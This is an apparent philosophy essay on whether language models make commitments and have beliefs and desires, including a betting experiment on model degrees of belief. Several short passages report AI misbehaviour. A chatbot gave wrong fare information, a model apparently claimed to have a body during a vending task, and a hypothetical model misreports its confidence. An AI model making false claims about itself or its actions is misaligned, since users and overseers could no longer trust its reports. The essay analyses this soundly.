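Language models are much better than parrots at following what one claim implies about another. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) points out that a text-only model may still not fit Brandom's theory, which gives perceptual experience a role in inference, though a model that also processes images might. It is harder to say whether a model can be obliged to give anyone reasons for what it says. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies Brandom's account to exaggerated claims, which other people use as premises, though nobody will ever hold the speaker responsible for the results.

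Suppose a student tells a model that her scholarship form is due on Friday, and it replies, "I promise I'll remind you on Thursday evening." The model has no calendar and cannot start a conversation, so Thursday passes without a reminder. If she complains in the same conversation, the model will probably apologise and say that it shouldn't have promised. It then treats the earlier sentence as a commitment of its own that it wasn't entitled to make, which is a kind of scorekeeping. If she complains in a new conversation, and the model keeps no memory of the old one, it has no record of the promise. She can still say that it broke its word, but it can do nothing for her that any other copy of the model couldn't.

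She might do better to complain to the company. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his journey. The airline's rules did not allow this, and it refused to pay him. The British Columbia tribunal that heard his case said Air Canada had in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

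In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that all conversation with language models is asymmetric, in that only the people involved decide whether an output is correct and only they answer for it. On this account, making a commitment means being in a position where others can challenge and sanction you, and no improvement in a model's abilities can put it in that position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could.

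This describes the student's situation well, but it also suggests that the barrier is lower than it first seemed. If standing depends on institutions, a legislature could create it. Companies have no feelings, yet they make promises and pay damages. The law could require every assistant to have a fund from which users could recover their losses. Many people would call this insurance and deny that anyone had held the *assistant* to its promise, because losing the money would not matter to it. When a company pays damages, the loss usually matters to some of the people in it.

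*Can machines be people?* (Sparrow 2012) supports this reaction. It argues that a machine can be responsible for what it does only if we can punish it. We can punish it only if punishing it unjustly would wrong it, and nobody can wrong something without moral standing. So a machine can be responsible only if its interests already count. This is convincing about blame, but promises may require less. People stop accepting promises from someone who keeps breaking them, and losing the entitlement to make promises is a sanction within the practice whether or not it hurts, of a kind Brandom allows for.

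### Two speakers and one object

Brandom's scorekeepers track one another, but Davidson also wanted speakers to share a world. Suppose a child says "dog" when a dog comes in. The dog causes her to say it, but so do the light from the dog and the activity in her eyes. Davidson used *triangulation* to explain why the word is about the dog. Her mother responds to the dog too, and each of them responds to the other's response. The dog is where the two lines of causes meet. The triangle also allows for error, because the child can say "dog" when her mother sees a fox. Davidson didn't think the triangle was enough for thought, since animals that hunt together also respond to their prey and to each other. He thought each speaker must also understand that one of them may be wrong.

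Davidson applied similar ideas to machines in "Turing's Test" (1990). In Alan Turing's test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Davidson objected that the test shows the interrogator too little behaviour, whereas a common complaint is that it looks only at behaviour. The linguist who worked out what Ona meant by "sela bo" could not have done so from a transcript, because he had to see when it was raining. Someone who reads sensible English on a screen assumes that the words have their usual meanings, but the words may have those meanings only because the programmer meant something by them. Davidson thought the interrogator should also be able to observe how the machine deals with the things it talks about.

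*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) makes a related argument about words like "know". Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it is Burundi. She then asks BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model, and gets the same answer. She might naturally say that both knew. But Bob understands that Alice asked the question and that his answer will affect what she believes. He can also look at a map, ask a friend or argue the point with her. BOT can do none of this, and Shanahan concludes that it has no beliefs in the full sense, because a belief about the shared world requires the ability to change one's mind in response to evidence from it.

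He is more critical of the language model on its own. He argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing where Burundi is. Otherwise, someone who knew that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would know that "twinkle twinkle little", which makes no sense. The example shows that predicting words doesn't always amount to knowing a fact, but it doesn't rule out that it sometimes does. A good way to predict what people write about borders may be to keep track of where the borders are.

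Shanahan's argument about BOT depends on what else the system can do, and he considers several additions. He thinks talk of belief is more compelling if BOT can consult Wikipedia, but only when applied to the whole system, not the language model inside it. A model that describes photographs may output "dog" because dogs often appear beside kennels, and it can't go and check whether a dog is there. In a robot called SayCan, a language model suggests useful actions and a separate component uses the robot's sensors to estimate which are possible. But the language model learned its words from text, not by talking to people while doing things with them.

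In a note published in 2024, Shanahan denied ever holding that language models are *merely* predictors of words, as some readers had taken the paper to say. He was asking, in the spirit of Wittgenstein, how we use words like "believe" and whether we should extend them to things as unusual as language models. In the 2022 paper, he had written that a system based on a language model might in principle deserve to have beliefs ascribed to it. Before the 2024 note, he had also described conversation with a model as a kind of role play.

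### A shared moral life

Sparrow requires more of a machine than sharing a world of dogs and maps with us. He imagines a hospital with a diagnostic computer that can converse like a person. After a fire, there is enough power to keep only one of two patients alive, and the senior doctor has to choose. Later the computer's battery starts to fail. It will never work again if it loses power, and it begs for the power that is keeping the surviving patient alive. Under Sparrow's test, the machine is a person only if this second choice has the same character as the first, so that a reasonable doctor could be torn between the patient and the machine and might be haunted by having let the machine die.

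People easily become attached to machines, so it isn't enough that some people would be upset. Sparrow therefore distinguishes what we can say from what we can seriously mean. Someone may refuse to hit a robot because "it would hurt", but would she mark its grave, or turn to friends for comfort after destroying it? He draws on Wittgenstein, Winch and the philosopher Raimond Gaita for the idea that "death" and "remorse" get their sense from how people grieve, including their tone of voice and the look on their faces. A machine would have to be capable of much richer relationships than typed conversation allows before we could seriously apply these words to it.

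Sparrow answers the objection that this only reports our prejudices by saying that he is asking which responses would make sense, not which ones people have. But people once found it natural not to grieve for slaves as they grieved for their own families, and critics had to show them that their concepts already applied more widely than they thought. Sparrow's argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that a machine is a person. It bears less directly on meaning, because a machine might make an assertion and answer for it even if nobody had reason to mourn it.

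### An assistant that stays for two years

Suppose a small theatre uses an assistant built on a language model to keep its accounts. The assistant reads bank statements, sends invoices, and keeps notes that it consults every day. One morning it reports that the theatre spent £1,240 on hiring lights. Ruth, the manager, says the figure is too high. They check the invoice, and the assistant finds that it counted the deposit twice. It corrects the accounts and makes a note. Three months later, it checks for the same mistake before sending her the figures.

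The tools and the memory supply most of what Shanahan found missing in BOT, since the assistant changes its answer because of evidence that Ruth can check too. They also provide Davidson's triangle, because the assistant and Ruth respond to the same invoice and to each other, and one of them turns out to be wrong. The invoice is text for Ruth too, and people keep track of debts through documents, so a sceptic could not easily dismiss it as just more text. If Ruth and the assistant were discussing whether the stage was wet, the assistant would need a camera or some other sensor.

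Long use matters because Davidson thought meaning depends on history. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact double of him. He denied that the double would mean anything by its words, since it had never learned them. After two years, the assistant has a history of handling this theatre's bills, as well as what it took from other people's writing. It can also list its promises and tell Ruth which ones it can no longer keep. Unlike a honeybee scout, it can object when someone breaks the rules, for instance if Ruth approves a payment without the second signature the theatre requires.

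However, if the assistant promises to pay the electrician by Monday and fails, the theatre pays the late fee and Ruth apologises. She can stop it from making payments, which is a real loss of entitlement. Whether this could wrong the assistant depends on whether anything matters to it, which we can't establish from its notes or years of service. If the developer replaces the language model overnight and leaves the notes in place, it isn't clear who made the promise to the electrician.

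## Is the behaviour of language models well explained by beliefs?

Ruth's assistant writes in its notes that the theatre has paid the electrician. The same morning it leaves him off the list of unpaid bills, and it objects when Ruth begins a second transfer to him. An observer can explain all of this by saying that the assistant believes the theatre has paid him, and can predict that if he sends a reminder, the assistant will cite the payment in its reply. For an interpretationist, this kind of success makes the ascription true. Researchers can measure how well such predictions succeed.

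### What would a chatbot have to want?

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the interpretationist test to chatbots in "What Does ChatGPT Want?" (2025). In their version, which Smolin and Wilder quote, the hypothesis that a system is rational and has certain beliefs and desires must predict its actions "sufficiently well". The hypothesis must include desires because the same belief can lead to different actions. An assistant that believes the theatre has paid the electrician would object to a second payment only if it wanted the theatre not to pay twice, and would keep quiet if it wanted to ruin the theatre.

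By this test, what ChatGPT wants depends on which hypothesis about its desires best predicts its behaviour. One obvious hypothesis is that it wants to help. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, notes that people can anticipate ChatGPT's answers by treating it as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant with matching beliefs and goals. If someone asks it to plan a journey for 31 June, they can expect it to mention that June has thirty days.

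Another proposal is that a language model only wants to produce a likely next word. This fits whatever the model writes, just as the hypothesis that a lectern wants to stay put fits everything the lectern does. But an observer would have to run the network to find out which words are likely, so the proposal doesn't make the model's output any easier to predict.

A better rival to the hypothesis that the model wants to help is that it wants to play whatever part the conversation gives it, usually that of a helpful assistant. The two hypotheses lead to different predictions when a user writing a story asks the model to play a swindler. A model that wants to help should write the swindler's lines but not swindle the user out of her savings, while a model that only wants to play its part should be ready to do both. Shevlin, who cites Goldstein and Lederman on this point, adds that role play normally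 presupposes a real agent. An actor's character sounds angry because the actor intends him to. So the role-play hypothesis, taken literally, still attributes a desire to the model, though a different one.

It is uncertain whether any of these hypotheses predicts well enough. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examined whether the language models of 2024 had stable dispositions to act. They found some signs that the models did, but judged the evidence inconclusive.

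### Quasi-beliefs

Even conclusive evidence that beliefs explain a language model's behaviour well would not persuade someone who rejects interpretationism that the model has beliefs, and according to David Chalmers most philosophers reject it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers therefore proposes *quasi-interpretivism*, which uses the interpretationist's test without assuming that passing it is enough for belief. On this view, a system has a *quasi-belief* that *p* if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something that believes *p*. Roughly, the interpretation must make sense of what the system does and help to predict what it will do in a wide range of other cases. Chalmers defines quasi-desires in the same way. He uses this condition only to define a new term, whereas an interpretationist would use it to explain what belief is.

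Two people who disagree about machine minds can thus agree that Ruth's assistant quasi-believes the theatre has paid, and use this to predict its next message. Their agreement leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief, and whether the assistant has any mental states at all. Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs "cheap" in a passage that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover the floor. The prefix does not mean "fake", so someone who says that a model has *only* quasi-beliefs is making a further claim, which needs its own argument.

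A system can also lack quasi-beliefs, if its behaviour is too erratic for any interpretation to help explain it. Chalmers thinks current models are consistent enough in many areas to have a good number of quasi-beliefs. Congdon doubts that the notion is much use, since one prompt can reverse a model's apparent beliefs. An experiment can address their disagreement about how consistent models are.

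### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder carried out such an experiment in 2026. They gave language models many cases that each involved an unknown yes-or-no fact, and asked them various questions about each one. If a model acts as though it has a degree of belief about the fact, a single hidden number, *z*, between 0 and 1, should explain what its answers have in common.

The cases came from three domains. The medical cases were profiles of patients from an American national health survey, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. One profile describes a 70-year-old man who doesn't smoke and has neither diabetes nor high blood pressure. In the Werewolf cases, the model read a transcript of a game between other language models, containing everything one innocent player could see, and the unknown fact was whether another player was a werewolf.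 The rest were social-science experiments, in which the model had to forecast which of two groups gave the higher average answer. In one, participants read a news item about either rising share prices or mobile phone networks, then rated how blue-collar workers had fared over the past year.

Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases from each domain and asked for 16 outputs on every case. Three were judgements of how likely the fact was, given as a number, as a point on a five-point scale, and as a choice between five ranges. The other thirteen were decisions. One simply asked, for example, whether the patient should have a screening test. The remaining twelve added a rule or a payoff, in three framings with four versions each:

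- a threshold, such as "screen if the probability is at least 20 per cent";
- costs, such as "failing to screen a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one";
- a bet, such as winning four points if the patient is sick and losing one if he isn't.

These three examples call for the same decision. A bet that wins *r* points or loses one has a positive expected value when *rz* is greater than 1 − *z*, or equivalently when *z* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). Smolin and Wilder used 2, 4, 9 and 19 for *r*, which gives thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

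Their formula connects *z* with each decision. Let P be the probability that the model says yes to a particular question. Then

log [P / (1 − P)] = α + β · log [*z* / (1 − *z*)],

where α and β are numbers estimated for that question. P / (1 − P) is the *odds* of a yes, so a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3. The formula makes the logarithm of the odds of a yes rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to the fact. If *t* is the degree of belief at which yes and no are equally likely, the formula can also be written as

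odds of yes = (odds of *z* ÷ odds of *t*)^β.

Smolin and Wilder require β to be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. When β is large, the model switches sharply from no to yes as *z* passes *t*. They assume that the numerical probability the model states varies randomly around an average of *z*, which lets them read *z* as a probability.

Success is meaningful only if the formula is this simple. With a complicated enough formula, one number could encode any set of answers, because its digits could list them. That would be like pairing the states of a rock with the moves of a chess game, where the order comes from the pairing.

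### A model that says 60 per cent and refuses the bet

A model outputs a 60 per cent probability that a patient has kidney disease, then declines a bet that would win two points if he has the disease and lose one if he doesn't. At that probability, the bet has an expected gain of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, so the refusal looks like evidence that the 60 per cent figure didn't express a belief.

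If the other fourteen answers all fit a *z* of about 0.25, however, the model was right to refuse the bet, which is worth taking only above one third. In that case, it acted on a low degree of belief but misreported it.

If they fit a *z* of 0.6, the model may need more confidence to bet than the payoffs require. Suppose that, over many patients, it accepts this bet half the time when *z* is 0.7, and that β is 4. The odds of 0.6 are 1.5 and the odds of 0.7 are about 2.33, so when *z* is 0.6 the odds that it accepts are (1.5 ÷ 2.33)⁴, or about 0.17, which is a probability of 15 per cent. If *z* were 0.9, it would accept more than 99 times in 100. An observer who knows its threshold can therefore use the belief to predict the refusal. A model with the same β but the threshold set by the payoffs, one third, would take the bet at 0.6 about 99 times in 100.

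The ascription fails if the model is just as likely to take such bets when its other answers suggest 30 per cent as when they suggest 90, because no value of *z* would then help to predict what it does.

A high threshold for betting could reflect a mistake or a dislike of risk, so Ramsey's problem of separating belief from desire arises again here. Smolin and Wilder decline to call the high threshold irrational.

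### How well the number predicts

They tested nine models: three sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. They estimated the formula on one set of cases and tested it on another. For each test case, they worked out *z* from the three likelihood judgements and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also predicted the judgements from the decisions.

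One measure is how often the predictions correctly rank two cases on which the model's answers differed. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. These models came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed threshold of *z*. The less capable models scored much lower. They were more likely to say yes when *z* was higher, but the connection was weak and noisy.

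Smolin and Wilder also tried two hidden numbers instead of one, and more flexible curves, but neither noticeably improved the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive success of all the other answers together. They also checked whether the decisions contained information that *z* did not capture about who was really ill or a werewolf. In capable models they found very little.

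The most demanding tests used kinds of question that had been left out when the formula was fitted. Smolin and Wilder used the same α and β for every framing, took the threshold from the instructions, and fitted the formula without the framing they wanted to predict. This let them test, for example, whether a model's responses to thresholds and costs predict how it will bet. They also held out domains, predicting forecasts of experiments from a formula fitted to patients and games, and then held out a framing and a domain together. For the most capable models, the rankings stayed close to perfect and the predictions still accounted for about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. The predictions were less accurate when Werewolf was the new domain and *z* came only from the likelihood judgements. For weaker models, accuracy was well below that on familiar questions.

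This transfer is the best evidence in the study for ascribing beliefs. A statistician who has seen thousands of a system's bets can often predict the next one without ascribing any beliefs to it. Predicting its bets from other kinds of decision, by assuming that it acts on what it thinks likely, is more impressive. An interpreter uses beliefs in the same way.

Two features of the method may make models look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. In every prompt, Smolin and Wilder asked the model to reason before answering, so a strong model could estimate a probability, work out the threshold and compare the two in writing. They also dropped any case in which a model failed to give all 16 answers in the required format, which removed 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but almost none for the two GPT models.

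The propositions were also very simple. Each case had one unknown fact with two possible values, and the model made each decision once, without having to deal with the results. Most beliefs are more complicated. Ruth's assistant has to track who is owed what, why, and since when, which one number could not express.

In twelve of the thirteen decisions, the model was also given a goal, in the form of a threshold, a set of costs or a bet. So the experiment tests the part of Goldstein and Lederman's hypothesis that concerns beliefs, but it supplies most of the desires instead of testing for them. The exception is the plain request to decide about screening, where the model's threshold shows how it weighs a missed illness against an unnecessary test. But a model could have the same threshold whether it wanted patients to be well or merely repeated the usual medical advice.

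### Do inconsistent answers show that there is no belief?

Smolin and Wilder cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found plenty of inconsistency, with models making contradictory choices depending on how a problem was framed. In their own results, weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was described differently. Such effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they show. These results cover only neutral descriptions of the same payoffs, so more emotional wording might still make a difference.

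Framing affects people's choices too. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the descriptions mentioned lives saved, 72 per cent chose to save 200 people for certain rather than take a gamble with the same average result. When equivalent descriptions mentioned deaths, 78 per cent chose the gamble. This effect is not usually taken to show that the students had no beliefs about the disease.

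A gap between what a model says and what it does would be more damaging, because the point of ascribing a belief is to connect the two. A 2025 paper that Smolin and Wilder cite found that models' stated confidence didn't match their actions. In the strongest models of 2026, stated probabilities predict decisions very well. But these decisions about testing patients were written answers, and no one carried them out.

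Practical tasks can show failures that a questionnaire misses. Shevlin describes a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending business in its offices. The model claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver goods to customers. Its apparent belief that it had a body didn't fit with anything else it could do. Smolin and Wilder's results don't show whether newer models have stopped making such claims during long tasks.

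Humans also say one thing and do another. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of some 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to these places, over 90 per cent of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. This inconsistency left most of the proprietors' other beliefs in place, such as the belief that they couldn't be in two towns at once. Davidson thought an interpreter needs this background of beliefs before she can call anything a mistake.

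Congdon objects that a model's quasi-beliefs change with the prompt. If he tells a model to act as a villain, he writes, they "invert instantly", so it would be better to speak of predictions that depend heavily on context. His observation still applies to the models of 2026, which take on a part when asked. Smolin and Wilder never gave their models a part, so their results don't count against him. They did find that one model, in separate runs, can reason to different degrees of belief about the same case.

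However, a model playing a villain reverses much less than Congdon suggests. To play a poisoner well, it has to go on treating arsenic as deadly, and it will still say that Paris is in France and keep track of who is in the room. The main change is in what the character wants and approves of. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know the model's values, but most of its ordinary factual beliefs stay the same.

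Prompts can affect people's opinions too. In 1948 American pollsters asked whether communist reporters should be free to work in the United States. Thirty-six per cent said yes when this question came first, but 73 per cent did when it followed one about American reporters in Russia. Some such changes are reasonable, because the earlier question reminds people of something they had overlooked. Similarly, a change in a model's answer counts against its having a belief only if the new prompt gives it neither new evidence nor a new task.

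There is also evidence, including a 2026 paper that Smolin and Wilder cite, that the probabilities models give break the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder's test could not detect most such errors, because they never asked a model for the probability of each of two facts and of both together. People make these errors too. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, most participants thought a woman was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller.

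If these failures ruled out beliefs, people would have no beliefs either. This counters one kind of argument against ascribing beliefs to models, but it gives no positive reason to ascribe them. Smolin and Wilder didn't put their sixteen questions to people, so we don't know whether a single number would predict a doctor's answers as well as it predicts GPT-5.6 Terra's.

### A risk calculator with beliefs?

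A short program could calculate a patient's risk of kidney disease from their age, weight and blood pressure, report the risk as a number, compare it with a threshold, and accept or decline bets. Its answers to all sixteen medical questions would fit Smolin and Wilder's formula at least as well as any language model's. If a good fit were enough for belief, the program would have beliefs about its patients.

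Some interpretationists would accept this, and Lederman and Mahowald stress that the theory is compatible with very simple creatures having attitudes. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, sees such results as a reason to abandon the theory. By the same reasoning, he writes, the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess and a robot vacuum cleaner wants to survey the flat for dust. He thinks these descriptions may be coherent and even predict behaviour but still be wrong, since Deep Blue might be processing data about positions without pondering any moves.

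His main worry is that "believe" and "want", which come from the description of living things, imply brain states and motives of a kind that machines lack. He gives the example of researchers at Anthropic who describe "functional emotions" in a model, although there is no agreed theory of what emotions are in people. He argues that this use of words causes confusion about what the systems are. He also finds explanations in terms of quasi-beliefs hollow, because they keep the vocabulary of psychology but remove its content, and they may miss complex states in the machine that have no human counterpart.

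DeVita proposes diagrams called *cognitive graphs*, in which "K-states", "B-states" and "D-states" replace knowledge, belief and desire. A K-state links a query to a store of information and then to an output. A B-state adds an estimate of certainty between 0 and 1. A D-state ranks the possible outputs by a goal.

The warning about words is sensible, especially when a company is talking to its customers. But as an argument that models have no beliefs, it assumes that a sentence like "Ona believes it is raining" is about her neurons, which interpretationists deny. A machine's lack of neurons is therefore no objection to their view. DeVita's certainty estimate also looks much like Smolin and Wilder's *z*. His B-state, as defined, connects one query with one output, whereas *z* connects a stated probability with a vote and a bet. If he added those connections, a B-state would have most of what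 an interpretationist means by a degree of belief.

Interpretationists can attribute beliefs to fewer things by requiring that the beliefs explain behaviour well. By Bennett's rule about mechanistic laws, we don't need beliefs to explain a thermostat, because "it switches on below 18 degrees" covers everything it does. We don't need them for the calculator either, since its whole behaviour follows from a few lines of arithmetic. Nobody has a comparably short description of what a language model will say about kidneys, werewolves and surveys, so there are fewer alternatives to explaining its behaviour by beliefs. Some odd cases remain, such as the vacuum cleaner, which may still have beliefs to a small degree because its map helps to explain many different detours.

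### More and less like a belief

Shevlin thinks it is a mistake to look for a sharp line. He argues that language models may be *minimal cognitive agents*, which have beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps few other mental states. He distinguishes *deep* mental concepts, which require a particular kind of inner process, from *shallow* ones, which mostly concern what a system can do. Shallow concepts are like the verb "fly", which applies to aeroplanes although they don't flap their wings, and deep ones are like "swim", which few people would apply to a submarine.

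Mental imagery is a fairly deep concept in this sense. Some people say they never picture anything, yet they can tell whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. Psychologists say that these people manage without imagery, not that they have another kind of imagery. Shevlin counts nausea and pain as deep too, so he doesn't expect to find them in a language model. He thinks belief is shallower because people ascribe it based on long-term patterns. If a friend refuses meat and campaigns against factory farms, we say she believes that eating meat is wrong, without needing to know how her brain stores this belief.

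Some philosophers deny that belief is shallow. For Fodor, a belief requires a representation with the right internal structure. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a representationalist approach, whose followers look for such states inside the network. Other theorists count typically human features as part of belief, such as the discomfort people feel when evidence contradicts what they believe. Shevlin allows that models probably lack some of these features, but thinks that whether belief requires them depends on what the concept is for. Similarly, insects and mammals detect light with different kinds of cell, and someone who studies mammalian eyes will treat the mammalian kind as essential, while someone who studies animal vision in general will not.

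He then suggests placing beliefs on several scales: how readily they respond to evidence, how freely they combine with other states in reasoning, and how much feeling they involve. Human beliefs vary in these ways. A religious conviction may shape a whole life, while a belief about where one left one's glasses lasts only until they are found. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't work out who did it or why. The philosopher Andy Egan places such delusions halfway between believing and imagining.

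On these scales, a chess computer has states that guide its moves and respond to the position, but it can't use them for anything outside the game. A language model has belief-like states about almost any subject that people write about, and it can combine them to reach new conclusions. Many of the states it acquires during a conversation last only until the conversation ends, and there is no evidence here that giving one up upsets it. Shevlin concludes that we can group models with people for some purposes without ignoring these differences or including chess computers. This also addresses Congdon's complaint that "quasi-belief" covers too much. Congdon notes that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, quasi-desires to know more about the person typing, although talking to it is nothing like talking to a language model.

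The scales don't always give an overall order. A dog has beliefs about far fewer things than a language model, but it remembers where it buried a bone and digs there without being asked. There may be no answer to which is more of a believer, and Shevlin doesn't say how to combine the scales or how high a system must score to count as one. It is often better to ask about the feature that matters. Before Ruth relies on the assistant's claim that the theatre has paid the electrician, she needs to know whether the assistant checked the bank statement and will remember the payment next week.

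## Is behaviour enough, or must an interpreter look inside the machine?

Smolin and Wilder tested models by asking them questions and predicting the answers, much as Dennett's interpreter would, without looking inside them. This can look like a return to behaviourism. Like Hempel's theory, the pure version of interpretationism implies that two systems that would behave alike in all circumstances have the same beliefs, however differently they work inside. But interpretationists do not share Hempel's aim of translating statements about the mind into statements without mental words.

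### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block argued that this consequence is false. He defended *psychologism*, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. His main example was a machine built to pass Turing's test.

Suppose the test lasts an hour. Nobody can type more than a certain amount in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers write and store every conversation in which the machine's side is sensible. After each remark from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything typed so far and prints the next line. If the judge begins with "My sister has broken her wrist," it might print "Oh no, which one?" Its answers are as good as a thoughtful person's, but Block thought the only intelligence in them was the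 programmers'.

The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke gave a similar machine a body in *Sense and Content* (1983). The body looks human and moves normally, but a computer on Mars controls it by radio. The computer stores an enormous list specifying what a normal person would do after any possible history of stimulation. Davidson's complaint that Turing's test shows the interrogator too little behaviour doesn't apply here, because the body can go to the window and, if it is raining, fetch an umbrella.

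An interpretationist could accept that both machines have beliefs. Nobody could read the lists, so ascribing beliefs would still be the only practical way to predict what the machines will do. But this seems to ascribe the beliefs to the wrong party. If a dying father writes a letter for each of his daughter's next twenty birthdays, the letters express his thoughts and hopes, and nobody ascribes those hopes to the box that holds the letters.

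Other philosophers have replied that no such machine could exist. Suppose the judge has only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn. After 27 remarks there are 1,000²⁷, or 10⁸¹, possible conversations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, because his claim was about what intelligence is. But the storage limit matters for real machines, since even a network with ten trillion adjustable numbers could not come close to storing the list. A language model may repeat some passages from memory, but to keep up a sensible conversation on any subject it must reuse the same inner resources. So its behaviour is evidence, though not very detailed, about what goes on inside it.

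*Behaviorism and psychologism* offers a different defence, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. A judge might support this by asking who won that afternoon's football match, which programmers who wrote the list last year could not have known. Block could let the machine receive the news as well, though this would require a still longer list, and Peacocke's computer already receives everything that reaches the body's eyes and ears.

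Interpretationists who don't want to ascribe beliefs to these machines could add the condition that the same inner state must help to produce many different responses. If someone deleted the line "Oh no, which one?" from Block's list, every other line about the sister would stay the same. But a person who forgot about the broken wrist might invite the sister to play tennis, offer her a heavy box to carry, and fail to ask how she was getting on. The condition doesn't require neurons, and it isn't arbitrary, because the point of ascribing a belief is to explain many actions by one thing. However, an observer who sees only behaviour can't be certain that a system meets it.

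### Three explanations of one habit

Indeterminacy gives interpreters another reason to look inside. An interpretation is indeterminate if an incompatible one fits all the evidence equally well. Some apparent cases are harmless, and Davidson compared them to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the numbers differ but the facts are the same. Doubling all the values a person places on outcomes is also harmless, because it doesn't change what she prefers. In other cases, more observation helps. A man who always takes the bus to work may like buses or dislike driving, and we could find out which by watching what he does when a train line opens.

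Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a worse kind, which no amount of observation removes. They consider programs that try to infer what people want from what they do. They divide an explanation of behaviour into two parts. The *reward function* R gives a value to each action in each situation, and the *planner* p turns those values into choices. The person's *policy* π is what she would do in every situation. An explanation fits when p(R) = π.

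Suppose that every evening Vera can either smoke or not smoke, and she always smokes. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Value of smoking | Value of not smoking | How Vera chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | She does whatever has the higher value |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | She does whatever has the lower value |
| No goals | 0 | 0 | She smokes, whatever the values are |

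Asking Vera whether she enjoys smoking doesn't settle the matter, because her answer is another piece of behaviour. If she says yes, a defender of the anti-rational explanation can add that she wants people to know she hates smoking but always says what will mislead them. Any policy can be explained in both ways. If we give the value 1 to whatever a person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, she maximises value, and if we reverse the signs, she minimises it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that, for *any* reward function, some planner turns it into the behaviour we observe.

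Simplicity gives us little reason to prefer the rational explanation to the anti-rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. By this measure, the anti-rational explanation is hardly more complex than the rational one, because a programmer can turn either into the other by adding two minus signs, one to the values and one to the way Vera chooses.

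The three explanations in the table are also about as simple as any explanation can be. A short program can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, and another short program can produce each of the three explanations from the policy. So if K is the complexity of the simplest explanation that fits, each of the three has a complexity of at most K + c, where c is a small constant. The size of c depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that someone could invent a language in which the result fails.

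A sensible friend might say that Vera wants to stop but usually gives in to her craving. A full statement of this would have to specify how strong the craving is, when it comes and what else weakens her resolve. Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that sensible explanations are always more complex than the ones in the table. In an experiment they mention, people's bids for goods depended partly on the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect that seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what someone wants would have to separate such effects from their real preferences for each product. If Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture is true, preferring simpler explanations would lead us to the wrong ones. Even if it is false, we cannot use simplicity to choose between a sensible explanation and its reversal.

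### What may we assume about a machine?

The principle of charity excludes the anti-rational Vera. As Malcolm's argument about the man and the ladder implied, someone who never did anything to get what she supposedly wanted would not want it. Chalmers similarly allows that artificial systems may have a psychology very unlike ours, but expects them to do what they believe will bring about what they desire, because this is plausibly part of what belief and desire are. If so, we can assume this much of a machine for the same reason we assume it of a person.

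By Bennett's rule, the explanation without goals may be the best of the three for a single habit. It does worse when she finds the shop shut, drives to the petrol station and then borrows a cigarette from a neighbour. A planner that ignores all values could produce each of these actions, but only if someone listed them one by one.

However, charity can also make Vera seem too rational. She may have thrown away her cigarettes every New Year for a decade and started again each time. An interpreter who assumes she always does what she most wants will conclude that she wants to smoke. Allowing for random slips doesn't help, because hers are not random, and an interpreter who expects random slips will mistake a repeated one for a preference. Yet people often agree about when someone is acting against her own wishes. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, they can agree only because they share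 *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable. People could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone, because the behaviour also fits the rival explanations.

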